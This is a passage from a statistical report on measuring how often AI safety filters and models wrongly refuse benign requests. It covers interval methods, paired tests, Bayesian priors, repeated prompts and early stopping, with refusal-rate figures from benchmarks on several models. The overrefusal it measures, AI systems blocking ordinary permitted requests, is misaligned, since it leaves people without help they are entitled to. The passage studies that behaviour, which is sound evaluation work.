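| 1% | 299 | $25 | $2,990 | $7,475 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $252 | $29,950 | $74,875 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | $503 | $59,900 | $149,750 |

These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided interval needs 368 requests in the first row instead of 299.

A plan that allows no blocks often fails even when the filter is good enough. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the 1% threshold, the chance that 299 requests all get through is only 22%. Allowing a block or two helps, at the price of a larger sample:

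| Blocks allowed | Requests needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of success if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of success if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The tester must pick a row of the table before testing. A tester who sends 299 requests, sees one block and then extends the test to 473 gives the filter two chances to pass, a problem the next section discusses. The table also shows that the test works best when the filter's true rate is far below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.5%, the tester needs well over a thousand requests to have a good chance of showing that it is below 1%.

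Sometimes the goal is to estimate a rate rather than to show that it is low. The Wald formula is good enough for this kind of planning, even though it is a poor choice for reporting the result. For a margin of $m$ on either side, the sample needs to be about

$$n \approx \frac{3.84\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Suppose the tester expects a rate of about 2% and wants to know it to within 1 percentage point. The formula gives 753 requests. If the filter blocks 15 of them, the Wilson interval runs from 1.2% to 3.3%, close to the 1% to 3% the tester wanted. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests, or about 3,000. For a rate near 40%, like the one Wintermute and colleagues found for OpenAI's filter on Routine tasks, a margin of 5 points takes about 370 independent tasks, six times the 61 in that benchmark.

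### Coverage in simulations

Coverage is hard to check on a real filter because nobody knows the true rate, so researchers use simulations. They pick a true rate, generate many samples from it, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain that rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated AI benchmarks, where the rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The mathematics is the same for the share of requests a filter blocks. In the setting with independent questions, they drew 100 true rates evenly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 samples at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 samples in total. They repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds.

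At 100 questions, Wald intervals with a stated confidence level of 95% had 92.5% coverage, and coverage was worse in smaller samples. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to the stated level at every sample size. Wald intervals also failed on real results in the same paper. On a tool-use test with 20 questions, some models' intervals had zero width and others extended outside the 0–100% range.

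The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all rates from 0% to 100%. Most of those rates are far from either end of the scale, and Wald does reasonably well there, but overrefusal rates are often a few percent. With 50 requests and a true rate of 2%, the filter blocks nothing in 36% of samples. Each of those samples gives a zero-width Wald interval that misses the true rate, so Wald's coverage is about 64%.

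In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested more extreme rates while choosing default methods for the statistics package evalstats. The simulation used 12 pass rates, seven of them within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and generated 2,000 samples for each combination of pass rate and sample size. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the pass rates. The last column gives the lowest coverage for any combination of pass rate and sample size.

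| Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 80 items | 100 items | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| t | 72.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.1% | 89.0% |

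The bootstrap can also fail on small samples, despite its reputation for working when formulas don't. It draws thousands of new samples, with replacement, from the tester's data and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If the original sample has no blocks, neither do the new ones, and the interval again has zero width. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The t interval replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier, 2.14 for 15 items, but it also has zero width when there are no blocks, because the estimated standard error is zero. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, an approach the next section explains, and its coverage is about as good as Wilson's.

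A second test drew small samples from the results of large real benchmarks and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true value. Wald did better than on the artificial data, with coverage of 84.9% at 15 items and 94.9% at 100, while Wilson stayed at about 96%. Wald probably did better because fewer of the benchmark scores were near 0% or 100%. The artificial data is therefore a better guide to a filter with a low false positive rate.

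Neither study tested block rates as low as those of many filters. Arawjo's lowest rate was 2%, and the most extreme rate in Bowyer and colleagues' fixed-rate tests was 95%, which is equivalent to a block rate of 5%. For rates of 0.1% or 0.5%, coverage can be calculated directly from the binomial formula, and the Wilson interval performs less well there.

### Is Clopper-Pearson too cautious?

Bowyer and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "overly conservative", meaning wider than necessary, and recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. If a nominal 95% interval actually has 98% coverage, it gives a less precise estimate than the sample allows.

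Coverage exceeds 95% because the number of blocked requests must be a whole number. With 50 requests and a true rate of 2%, as before, the Clopper-Pearson interval contains 2% whenever the count is 3 or less, which happens 98.2% of the time. Excluding 2% at a count of 3 would reduce coverage to 92.2%. No cut-off gives exactly 95%, and Clopper-Pearson always keeps coverage at or above that level. The Wilson interval excludes 2% at a count of 3, so its coverage in this case is 92.2%.

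In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper-Pearson intervals had an average coverage of 97.6% across all settings and were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a tester who wants the Clopper-Pearson guarantee without the extra width would need roughly 20% more requests. These would cost very little for short questions, but about $600 for a test with 300 agent runs. On a score that combines an interval's width with a penalty for misses, the two methods were nearly tied (0.244 for Wilson and 0.248 for Clopper-Pearson, where lower is better).

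The argument for Clopper-Pearson is that good average coverage over many possible rates doesn't guarantee good coverage for the one filter being tested. Arawjo chose Wilson as the default despite a stated preference for erring on the cautious side. Wilson's worst-case coverage in the simulation was 90.8%, but that figure depends on which rates the simulation included. With 100 requests and a true rate of 0.17%, Wilson's coverage is only 84%, because a single block pushes the lower end of the interval to 0.18%, just above the true rate. Clopper-Pearson's coverage in the same case is about 99%.

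That failure makes a filter look slightly worse than it is. Wilson can also err in the other direction, which is more serious if a company wants to claim that its filter is nearly harmless. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound falls below 1% after 268 requests without a block, while the exact calculation requires 299. If the true rate is 1%, all 268 requests will get through 6.8% of the time, so a company relying on Wilson would have a 6.8% chance of making a false claim while reporting a 5% chance of error.

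The choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson depends on what the interval is for. Wilson is the better default for describing a rate, especially across many topics or filters, where readers want coverage close to 95% on average. Clopper-Pearson is better for claiming that a rate is below a threshold, since the claim is about one filter and the extra caution protects whoever relies on it. The two intervals differ much less from each other than either does from Wald. In the sample with 3 blocks in 60, their upper ends differ by 0.2 percentage points.

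### Comparing two rates

An interval for the difference between two refusal rates is a better way to judge whether one system refuses more than another, or whether an update made a filter stricter, than checking whether the two rates' separate intervals overlap. Overlap is a poor test because the intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear.

In a typical case, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026, *Toward Stable Value Alignment*) built a module that steers a language model away from harmful answers as it writes. The module is not a safety filter in this report's sense, but the same statistics apply. They measured overrefusal by running the model with and without the module on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble dangerous requests. The model wrongly refused 14.8% of these prompts without the module and 16.4% with it. Chen and colleagues call this increase modest and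 take it as a sign that the module acts mainly on content that is actually unsafe.

The two rates correspond to 37 and 41 refusals, so the whole increase is four prompts. If the two sets of results were independent, their variances would add up, and a 95% interval for the difference would be

$$(\hat p_2-\hat p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}} = 1.6 \pm 6.4 \text{ points}$$

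The Wald interval for the difference runs from -4.8 to +8.0 points. With about 40 refusals on each side, the approximation is fine here. A more careful method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives the same endpoints to the nearest tenth of a point.

On this calculation, the module could have reduced false refusals by almost 5 percentage points or raised them by 8, more than half the original rate. The results therefore don't establish that false refusals increased, or that any increase was modest. The second point matters more for a safety paper, because readers can easily mistake a statistically insignificant difference for a small one. Detecting a true increase from 14.8% to 16.4% with independent samples, at the usual 80% power, would take about 8,100 prompts per system.

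Detecting a large difference takes far fewer items. In the *BioFirewall* counts from the first section, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of 100 benign items and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18. If we treat these as independent samples, the difference is 19 points, with an interval from about 7 to 31, so 100 items each are enough to show that Sonnet 5 refused items of that kind more often.

### McNemar's test for paired results

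Both versions of the model answered the same 250 XSTest prompts, but the unpaired interval doesn't take this into account. Some prompts sound so alarming that nearly any model refuses them, and others are rarely refused. In an unpaired comparison, this variation between prompts adds to the uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues point out that when two systems answer the same questions, the effects of the individual questions largely cancel out, which makes the comparison more precise as long as the systems tend to do badly on the same questions.

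Each prompt in a paired test has one of four outcomes: both systems refuse, both answer, only the first refuses, or only the second refuses. Prompts on which the systems agree add equally to both refusal counts, so they don't affect the difference between the counts. If only the first system refuses $b$ of the $n$ prompts and only the second refuses $c$, the second system's refusal rate minus the first's is $(c-b)/n$.

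McNemar's test uses only these disagreements. If the systems are equally likely to refuse, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss between "only the first" and "only the second". The exact version of the test calculates how often $b+c$ coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction:

$$P = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

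If $b$ and $c$ are equal, $P$ is 1. Five disagreements that all go the same way give $P = 0.06$, and six give $P = 0.03$, so the exact test cannot reach the usual 5% level with fewer than six disagreements.

Chen and colleagues report the two refusal rates but not the number of prompts on which the two versions disagreed, so we can infer only that $c$ is 4 larger than $b$. The version with the module may have refused the same 37 prompts as the original plus four more, or the two versions may have refused entirely different prompts. The table shows these two extremes and one case in between, with an approximate interval for the difference in each.

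| Refused only without the module | Refused only with the module | Exact P-value | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.13 | -0.3 to +3.5 points |
| 8 | 12 | 0.50 | -2.1 to +5.2 points |
| 37 | 41 | 0.73 | -5.4 to +8.5 points |

The intervals use a method by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price, which adds one prompt to each kind of disagreement before applying a Wald-style formula. This keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when there are few disagreements. Arawjo recommends it for paired yes-or-no results because its coverage never fell below 90% on artificial or real data. A Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for the same purpose had slightly lower minimum coverage, at 89%.

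None of the possible splits makes the increase statistically significant on the exact test, but they lead to quite different conclusions about how large it could be. In the first row, an increase of more than 3.5 points is unlikely, which would support calling the increase modest. In the last row, an increase of 8 points remains possible. The truth is probably closer to the first row, since both versions share the same underlying model and are likely to refuse many of the same prompts. Publishing the number of disagreements would have shown which row applies, without any more samples.

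If the gap were slightly larger, the test result would also depend on the missing counts. Suppose the version with the module had refused 47 prompts instead of 41. If it refused the same 37 prompts as the other version plus ten more, the P-value would be 0.002. If the versions disagreed on 70 prompts, with 40 refused only by the version with the module and 30 only by the other, the P-value would be about 0.28.

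Occasionally two models' refusal rates differ so much that the overlap between their refusals doesn't matter. If both models in *BioFirewall* saw the same 100 distinct benign items, the evidence for a difference would be weakest if they never refused the same one. They would then disagree on 55 items, split 37 to 18, with a P-value of about 0.015. Any overlap would make the evidence stronger.

The exact McNemar test is conservative for the same reason as Clopper-Pearson, which is that it works with whole numbers. When the two systems in Arawjo's simulations were equally good, the exact test found a difference only 1.0% of the time, below the acceptable 5%. The mid-P variant counts only half of the probability of the observed split. It raised the false positive rate to 1.9% and detected real differences 33% of the time instead of 28%. Arawjo recommends it for small paired tests. In the first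 row of the table, it would give a P-value of 0.06 instead of 0.13, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Pairing can also make a test much cheaper. Suppose again that the true refusal rates are 14.8% and 16.4%, and that the systems disagree on 8% of prompts, as in the middle row. Detecting the difference would take about 2,400 prompts instead of 8,100, with each system answering all of them.

McNemar's test requires exactly one result per prompt from each system. If each system makes several attempts, as on Terminal-Bench, the tester can instead take the difference between the two models' success rates on each task. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, this gives 89 differences averaging 3.7 points, and their spread determines the margin of error. A standard deviation of 15 points gives a margin of 3.1 points, which makes the gap statistically significant, while a standard deviation of 30 points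 gives a margin of 6.2 points, which does not. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the per-task results to tell which applies.

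## Bayesian estimates, repeated prompts and early stopping

Binomial intervals use only the current sample, but testers often know more, such as how often the previous version of the filter blocked benign requests. Ignoring that knowledge is wasteful when an agent run costs $10 or an expert's label costs $25. Bayesian statistics can combine prior knowledge with new data.

### The Beta-binomial update

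A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes the tester's beliefs about the true rate $p$ before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each possible rate by the probability of the observed data at that rate, then rescales the results to a total probability of 1. This gives the posterior, which describes what the tester should believe after the test.

For $x$ blocks in $n$ requests, the probability of the data is proportional to $p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$. The usual prior is a Beta distribution, written Beta($a$, $b$), with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and mean $a/(a+b)$. Multiplying the two simply adds the exponents:

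$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\times p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x} = p^{a+x-1}(1-p)^{b+n-x-1}$$

The posterior is therefore Beta($a+x$, $b+n-x$). The numbers $a$ and $b$ act like blocks and answers from an earlier test, so the prior counts as $a+b$ queries. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate:

$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n} = \frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{x}{n}$$

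The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Updating it with the earlier sample of 3 blocks in 60 gives a Beta(4, 58) posterior, with a mean of 4/62, or 6.5%. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% credible interval of 1.8% to 13.7%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Unlike a confidence interval, the credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, provided that the prior and the binomial model are right.

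The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0% and 100% and adds the equivalent of only one query to the data. It gives a mean of 3.5/61, or 5.7%. Neither prior is perfectly neutral when blocks are rare. For example, after 200 queries without a block, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.50% and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.25%.

Now suppose the filter's previous version blocked 2 of 100 benign requests, and the tester uses Beta(2, 98) as the prior. The posterior is Beta(5, 155), with a mean of 3.1%. The prior counts as much as 100 queries, and there are only 60 new ones, so it gets 62.5% of the weight in the posterior mean.

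### Discounting an earlier version

Old results should get full weight only if the filter hasn't changed. After a retune, the tester can multiply both parameters of the old prior by a weight between 0 and 1, a method called a power prior. With a weight of 0.2, Beta(2, 98) becomes Beta(0.4, 19.6), which has the same mean of 2% but counts as 20 queries instead of 100.

| Prior | Counts as | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate is below 5% |
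|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 queries | 6.5% | 1.8% to 13.7% | 36% |
| Jeffreys | 1 query | 5.7% | 1.4% to 12.7% | 46% |
| Old version, 20% weight | 20 queries | 4.3% | 1.0% to 9.6% | 69% |
| Old version, 50% weight | 50 queries | 3.6% | 1.0% to 7.8% | 80% |
| Old version, full weight | 100 queries | 3.1% | 1.0% to 6.3% | 90% |

Past model updates offer some guidance on how much weight to give the prior, though no formula gives the right amount. Weidener and colleagues ran the same 47 benign biology prompts on successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 both refused about 33% of the time, and version 4.7 refused 77%. Suppose a tester had turned the results for 4.6 into a prior worth 47 queries, then sent 20 new prompts to 4.7 and seen 15 refusals. The posterior mean would have been 46%, with a credible interval of about 35% to 58%, far below the 77% measured on the full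 set.

A mixture prior guards against this. The tester might give a 50% probability to the old prior and 50% to a uniform one, in case the update changed everything. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards whichever prior predicted the new data better. With 3 blocks in 60, the old prior's probability rises to 84%, and the estimate is 3.7%. With 12 blocks in 60, it falls to 0.1%, and the estimate is 21%, compared with 9% from the old prior, Beta(2, 98), alone.

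Discounting doesn't help if the company has rewritten the filter's rules, as Anthropic did in August for biology. Some requests that used to break the policy are now benign, so the old count covers a different set of requests. The tester needs to relabel the old requests under the new rules or drop them.

A report that uses an informative prior should give the raw counts, so that readers can substitute their own prior. It should also show the result under a uniform or Jeffreys prior and identify where the conclusion changes. In the table, "the rate is probably below 5%" is false under both priors and true once data from the old version gets 20% weight, so the conclusion depends on the old data.

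### When the tester has a stake

A company testing its own filter has the most to gain from an informative prior, and usually has the best information to put into one. If the true rate is still 2%, the interval based on a Beta(2, 98) prior and 60 new queries is narrow and contains the true rate more than 99% of the time. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which presents a Bayesian framework for testing language models, counts the reuse of earlier evidence "when justified" as an advantage of the approach.

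But the company also decides which prior is justified. If the retune raised the true rate to 10%, the same nominal 95% interval would contain it only 25% of the time, while an interval based on the uniform prior would still contain it 95% of the time. Critics can also choose a prior that skews the estimate. A critic who starts from Beta(20, 80) will estimate a rate of 14% from 3 blocks in 60.

Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. They accept that informative priors can give tighter intervals, but point out that the best coverage requires knowing the true prior information, which is rarely available. Their argument is strongest for published claims, because readers can't check the choice of prior, whereas a company deciding internally whether to ship an update bears much of the harm from a bad prior itself. A published headline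 estimate should therefore use a uniform or Jeffreys prior. Any analysis with an informative prior should be shown beside it, with the prior's weight fixed before the new test.

### Why repeats are not new evidence

If a filter blocks the same question about vaccine storage five times, the tester learns that it reliably blocks that question, but the four extra blocks provide almost no evidence about whether it blocks other questions.

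To put a number on this, suppose a tester sends $M$ prompts $m$ times each. Each response's score still has variance $v = p(1-p)$, but any two responses to the same prompt now have correlation $r$. The total score for one prompt then has variance $mv + m(m-1)rv$, from $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances. The average over all $Mm$ responses has variance

$$\frac{v}{Mm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent requests that would be equally informative. If $r$ is 0, each repeat counts as an independent request, but if $r$ is 1, the design effect is $m$ and the effective sample size equals the number of prompts.

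Weidener and colleagues' RefusalBench leaderboard reports benign refusal rates with $n = 235$, which according to its notes is 47 prompts with five trials each. If the correlation between trials of the same prompt is $r = 0.8$, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.8 = 4.2$, so the 235 trials give about as much information as 56 independent ones. For Opus 4.7, the published Wilson interval of 71% to 82% would widen to about 64% to 86%.

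The true correlation may be even higher for some models. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on only 6 of 703 matched trials across all risk levels. Random variation between repeats would produce disagreements even between identical models, so this count limits how much variation there can be. Even if all six disagreements fell on benign prompts, $r$ would be at least about 0.94, and the 235 trials would be equivalent to at most about 49 independent trials. This is consistent with a filter that makes nearly the same decision every time it processes the same text. In a follow-up test, the overwhelming majority of the Anthropic models' refusals were marked as filtered content.

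The paper reports a correlation of only 0.022 for prompts, which would make the 235 trials equivalent to about 216 independent ones. But that figure pools 18 models whose benign refusal rates range from 0% to 92%. Differences between models account for most of the variation in the pooled data, which makes the prompts look unimportant. Calculating an interval for one model requires the correlation within that model.

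Repeating prompts can also exaggerate the evidence for a change. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Weidener and colleagues count 112 trials that only the newer version refused and one that only the older version refused. A majority vote over each prompt's five trials reduces these to 23 newly refused prompts and none that changed the other way. McNemar's exact test on 23 against 0 still gives a P-value below one in a million, so the change is real, but the evidence for it is 23 prompts rather than 112 independent trials.

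### How much repetition is worth paying for

Correlations are also high in other tests. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models to write fallacious arguments, running each combination of claim and prompt template five times. GPT-5.5 never refused 44.1% of the combinations and always refused 48.4%, which implies an $r$ of about 0.93. These were model refusals, so a filter could behave differently. For coding problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 across 16 models.

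Refusals by small open models seem less stable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four of them with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is), and 18% to 28% of prompts switched between refusal and answer at least once. A filter that checks the model's answers could also be unstable, since it reads a new answer each time. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt. That makes sense for deciding whether a model reliably refuses a particular prompt, but new prompts are usually better than repeated ones for estimating a rate over many possible requests.

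With unlimited repeats, the variance only falls to $r$ times its value for single runs. At $r = 0.8$, five runs per prompt narrow the interval by 8%, and infinitely many would narrow it by 11%. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the most efficient number of repeats, which in terms of $r$ is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

If an expert's label costs $25 and running a short question costs 8.4 cents, the formula gives about nine repeats at $r = 0.8$, because repeats cost so little compared with labels. If a run costs $10, the formula gives less than one, so the tester should run each prompt once. A pilot with two or three runs per prompt is enough to estimate $r$.

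The right interval also depends on whether the result should apply to new prompts. In Zhou and colleagues' data, treating all runs as independent made intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, but about twice as wide as needed for the same fixed set of problems. If a hospital cares only about its own 50 standard questions, the differences between those questions are part of what it wants to measure, and repeating the questions does reduce the remaining uncertainty.

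Different prompts can be near-repeats as well. DeflectBench used 15 templates with 80 claims each, and GPT-5.5 refused all or nearly all of the requests under some templates and none under others. DeflectBench calculated its published interval for GPT-5.5's overall refusal rate, 52.3% to 53.3%, by resampling the claims and keeping the templates fixed. If we treat the 15 templates as a sample of possible wordings, the margin of error grows from 0.5 to about 27 percentage points. An overrefusal test built from a few templates has the same weakness, however many topics it inserts into them.

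### Hierarchical models

The design effect corrects an interval after the fact. A hierarchical model instead describes how the data arose, with separate parameters for the overall rate and for the differences between prompts. Bowyer and colleagues use a version with one level of grouping, which here would be prompts with repeated trials:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1,1), \qquad d \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1)$$
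$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\bigr), \qquad y_{i,t} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the overall block rate, $\theta_t$ is the rate for prompt $t$, and $y_{i,t}$ is 1 if the filter blocks trial $i$ of that prompt. The parameter $d$ controls how similar the prompts are and determines the design effect's correlation, $r = 1/(1+d)$. For example, an $r$ of 0.8 means a $d$ of 0.25.

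Bowyer and colleagues provide about a dozen lines of Python that compute the credible interval. The program draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their priors and calculates the probability of the observed counts under each pair. It then resamples the pairs in proportion to those probabilities and takes the middle 95% of the resampled $\theta$ values as the interval.

They tested the method on simulated benchmarks with clusters of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. Of the methods they compared, only the hierarchical model had the right coverage across sample sizes. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals failed because they treat the questions as independent, and Wald intervals failed even with a standard correction for clusters. The simulation favours the hierarchical model, because the data came from the same model and priors that the analysis used. With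 real data the priors may fit less well. For example, the Gamma(1, 1) prior gives only a 6% probability to correlations above 0.94, which could matter in a test with few prompts.

In a different simulation, *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) found that nominal 94% intervals from a hierarchical model for yes-or-no results contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch also warns of low coverage when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%, as it is for many filters. Hierarchical intervals are still better than intervals that treat repeats as independent, but a tester should simulate data like their own before trusting the stated level.

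A test with several topics and repeated prompts needs another level. One common form is

$$\log\frac{p_{jk}}{1-p_{jk}} = \mu + u_j + v_{jk}, \qquad u_j \sim N(0,\sigma_u^2), \quad v_{jk} \sim N(0,\sigma_v^2)$$

where $p_{jk}$ is the block rate for prompt $k$ in topic $j$, $u_j$ is the effect of the topic and $v_{jk}$ is the effect of the prompt. The rate to report is the average of $p_{jk}$, which can be far from the rate for a typical prompt. If the typical prompt has a 1% chance of a block and the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 2, the average rate is about 4%, because a minority of prompts draw most of the blocks.

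A hierarchical model estimates each topic's refusal rate partly from its own data and partly from the other topics, which helps most where data are scarce. In RefusalBench, the four Anthropic models refused every benign trial about making proteins more stable, and the published interval is 94% to 100%. That interval treats the 60 trials as independent, but the topic has only three prompts. Three refusals in three independent prompts would give a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%. A hierarchical model would also use these models' average benign refusal rate of 44%. If that average counted as three extra prompts, the estimate for the topic would be about 72%. The model sets the weight of the average based on how much refusal rates vary between topics.

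Giving each prompt its own independent prior can greatly overestimate the overall block rate when blocks are rare. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models each prompt's refusal rate separately, with its own Beta prior, which is useful for finding individual prompts that behave unpredictably. But if a tester gave 47 prompts uniform priors, sent each five times and saw no blocks, each prompt's posterior mean would be 1/7. The estimated overall rate would then be 14%, with an interval of about 11% to 18%, because the 47 priors together count as 94 extra queries, half of them blocked. A hierarchical model avoids this by using the results from all the prompts to estimate how rare blocks are.

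### Stopping at the third block

Testers who pay by the query may want to stop as soon as they have seen enough. Suppose a tester decides to stop after three blocked requests, and the third block comes on query 60. Dividing blocks by queries gives an estimate of 3/60, or 5%. With this stopping rule, this method gives estimates that are too high on average because the last query is always a block.

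Let $N$ be the number of queries needed. The third block falls on query $n$ if two of the first $n-1$ queries are blocks and the next one is too:

$$P(N=n) = \binom{n-1}{2}p^3(1-p)^{n-3}$$

Leaving the final query out of both counts gives the estimate $2/(N-1)$. Its average value is

$$\sum_{n\ge3}\frac{2}{n-1}\binom{n-1}{2}p^3(1-p)^{n-3} = p\sum_{n\ge3}(n-2)\,p^2(1-p)^{n-3} = p$$

The last sum equals 1 because its terms are the probabilities that the second block falls on query $n-1$. The unbiased estimate is therefore 2/59, or 3.4%. If the true rate is 5%, the naive estimate $3/N$ averages 7.2%.

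The stopping rule also changes the exact confidence interval. If a test planned for 60 queries produces 3 blocks, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 1.0% to 13.9%. If the test was instead planned to stop at the third block, and that block came on the 60th query, the interval is 1.0% to 11.7%. The intervals differ because the calculation includes other results that could have occurred, and these depend on the stopping rule.

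The posterior is the same under both stopping rules, because the probability of the data is proportional to $p^3(1-p)^{57}$ in each case and the constant cancels when the posterior is rescaled. With a uniform prior, the estimate is 6.5% and the interval is 1.8% to 13.7% under either rule. Pilditch calls this the stopping rule principle and cites it as a key reason to use Bayesian methods for early stopping. This property is appealing because two testers with identical records of 60 queries would otherwise have to report different results if their stopping rules differed.

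Frequentists object that a tester can exploit the freedom to choose when to stop. The last section's test for a rate below 1% allows no blocks in 299 requests or one in 473. If the true rate is exactly 1%, a tester who tries both in turn raises the chance of wrongly passing the filter from 5% to 7.6%. A third attempt, allowing two blocks in 628, raises it to 9.3%. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that if a company compares a new interval with a threshold after every batch of data, the chance of at least one false alarm approaches 100% as the checks continue.

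Even with early stopping, posterior probabilities remain correct on average over the prior. If true rates vary across filters as the prior assumes, the rate will be below 1% in about 95% of the cases where a tester stops with a 95% probability that it is. But this average guarantee does not protect against wrongly concluding that a particular filter's rate is below 1% when it is just above. A tester with a stake in the result who picks both the prior and the stopping point should not rely on this guarantee.

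Pilditch's software, optstop, stops testing once a credible interval is narrow enough. In nine trials, each with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item, it cut 57% to 97% of the runs, and the scores changed by an average of 0.6 percentage points. But the interval also narrows quickly when no requests have been blocked, so testing can stop too early. In a simple Beta model with a uniform prior, a 97% interval becomes narrower than 5 percentage points after 68 requests without a block, yet a filter with a true rate of 2% would block none of 68 requests 25% of the time. For estimated rates below 1%, optstop therefore delays stopping by treating the interval as five times wider than it is.

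### Checking as often as you like

A tester who knows in advance when to check can correct for the repeated checks with few extra requests. If the 5% error allowance is split equally between two checks, the filter passes if it blocks none of the first 368 requests or at most one of the first 555. The total chance of wrongly passing a filter with an overrefusal rate of 1% is then at most 5%.

To check after every query, the tester needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate at once with a stated probability:

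$$P(p \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 95\%$$

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees its stated coverage for one sample size chosen in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this coverage can fail when the data determine when to stop. A confidence sequence remains valid no matter when or why the tester stops.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. It allots an error probability of $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ to the check after query $n$. These allotments add up to $\delta$, here 5%, over infinitely many checks. The interval at each check is the observed rate plus or minus

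$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

At 60 queries, $b_n$ is 32 percentage points. With 3 blocks, the interval would run from 0% to 37%, which is nearly useless. It is this wide partly because the formula allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a rate of 50%.

A better construction for rare blocks uses the Beta prior again. For each candidate rate $p$, the tester computes how probable the results were on average under the prior, divided by how probable they were under $p$:

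$$R_n(p) = \frac{B(a+x,\;b+n-x)\,/\,B(a,b)}{p^x(1-p)^{n-x}}$$

Here $B$ is the beta function, which normalizes the Beta distribution. If $p$ is the true rate, this ratio has an expected value of 1 after every query, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester therefore keeps every $p$ whose ratio is below 20.

For 3 blocks in 60 with a uniform prior, this gives 0.3% to 20%, about 50% wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval. With Beta(2, 98), the interval is 0.6% to 17%. The guarantee holds for any prior, as long as the tester chooses it before the test. A bad prior makes the interval wider but doesn't make it miss the true rate more often than stated, so this is a fairly safe way for a company to use what it knows about its own filter. The guarantee still requires independent requests, and repeated prompts would violate that assumption.

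The number of extra requests needed for continuous checking depends heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior, a tester who sees no blocks needs 984 requests to show that the rate is below 1%, compared with 299 for a fixed test. With a Beta(1, 999) prior, which has a mean of 0.1%, the tester needs only 327. At $10 per agent run, continuous checking with this second prior would add $280 to the $2,990 cost of the fixed test.

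Methods in this family also seem to work in practice. *CELEUS* (2026) tested two of them on real language-model evaluations, stopping once the interval was 5 points wide. The intervals missed the true value less than 5% of the time on every dataset.

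## How overrefusal benchmarks choose their prompts

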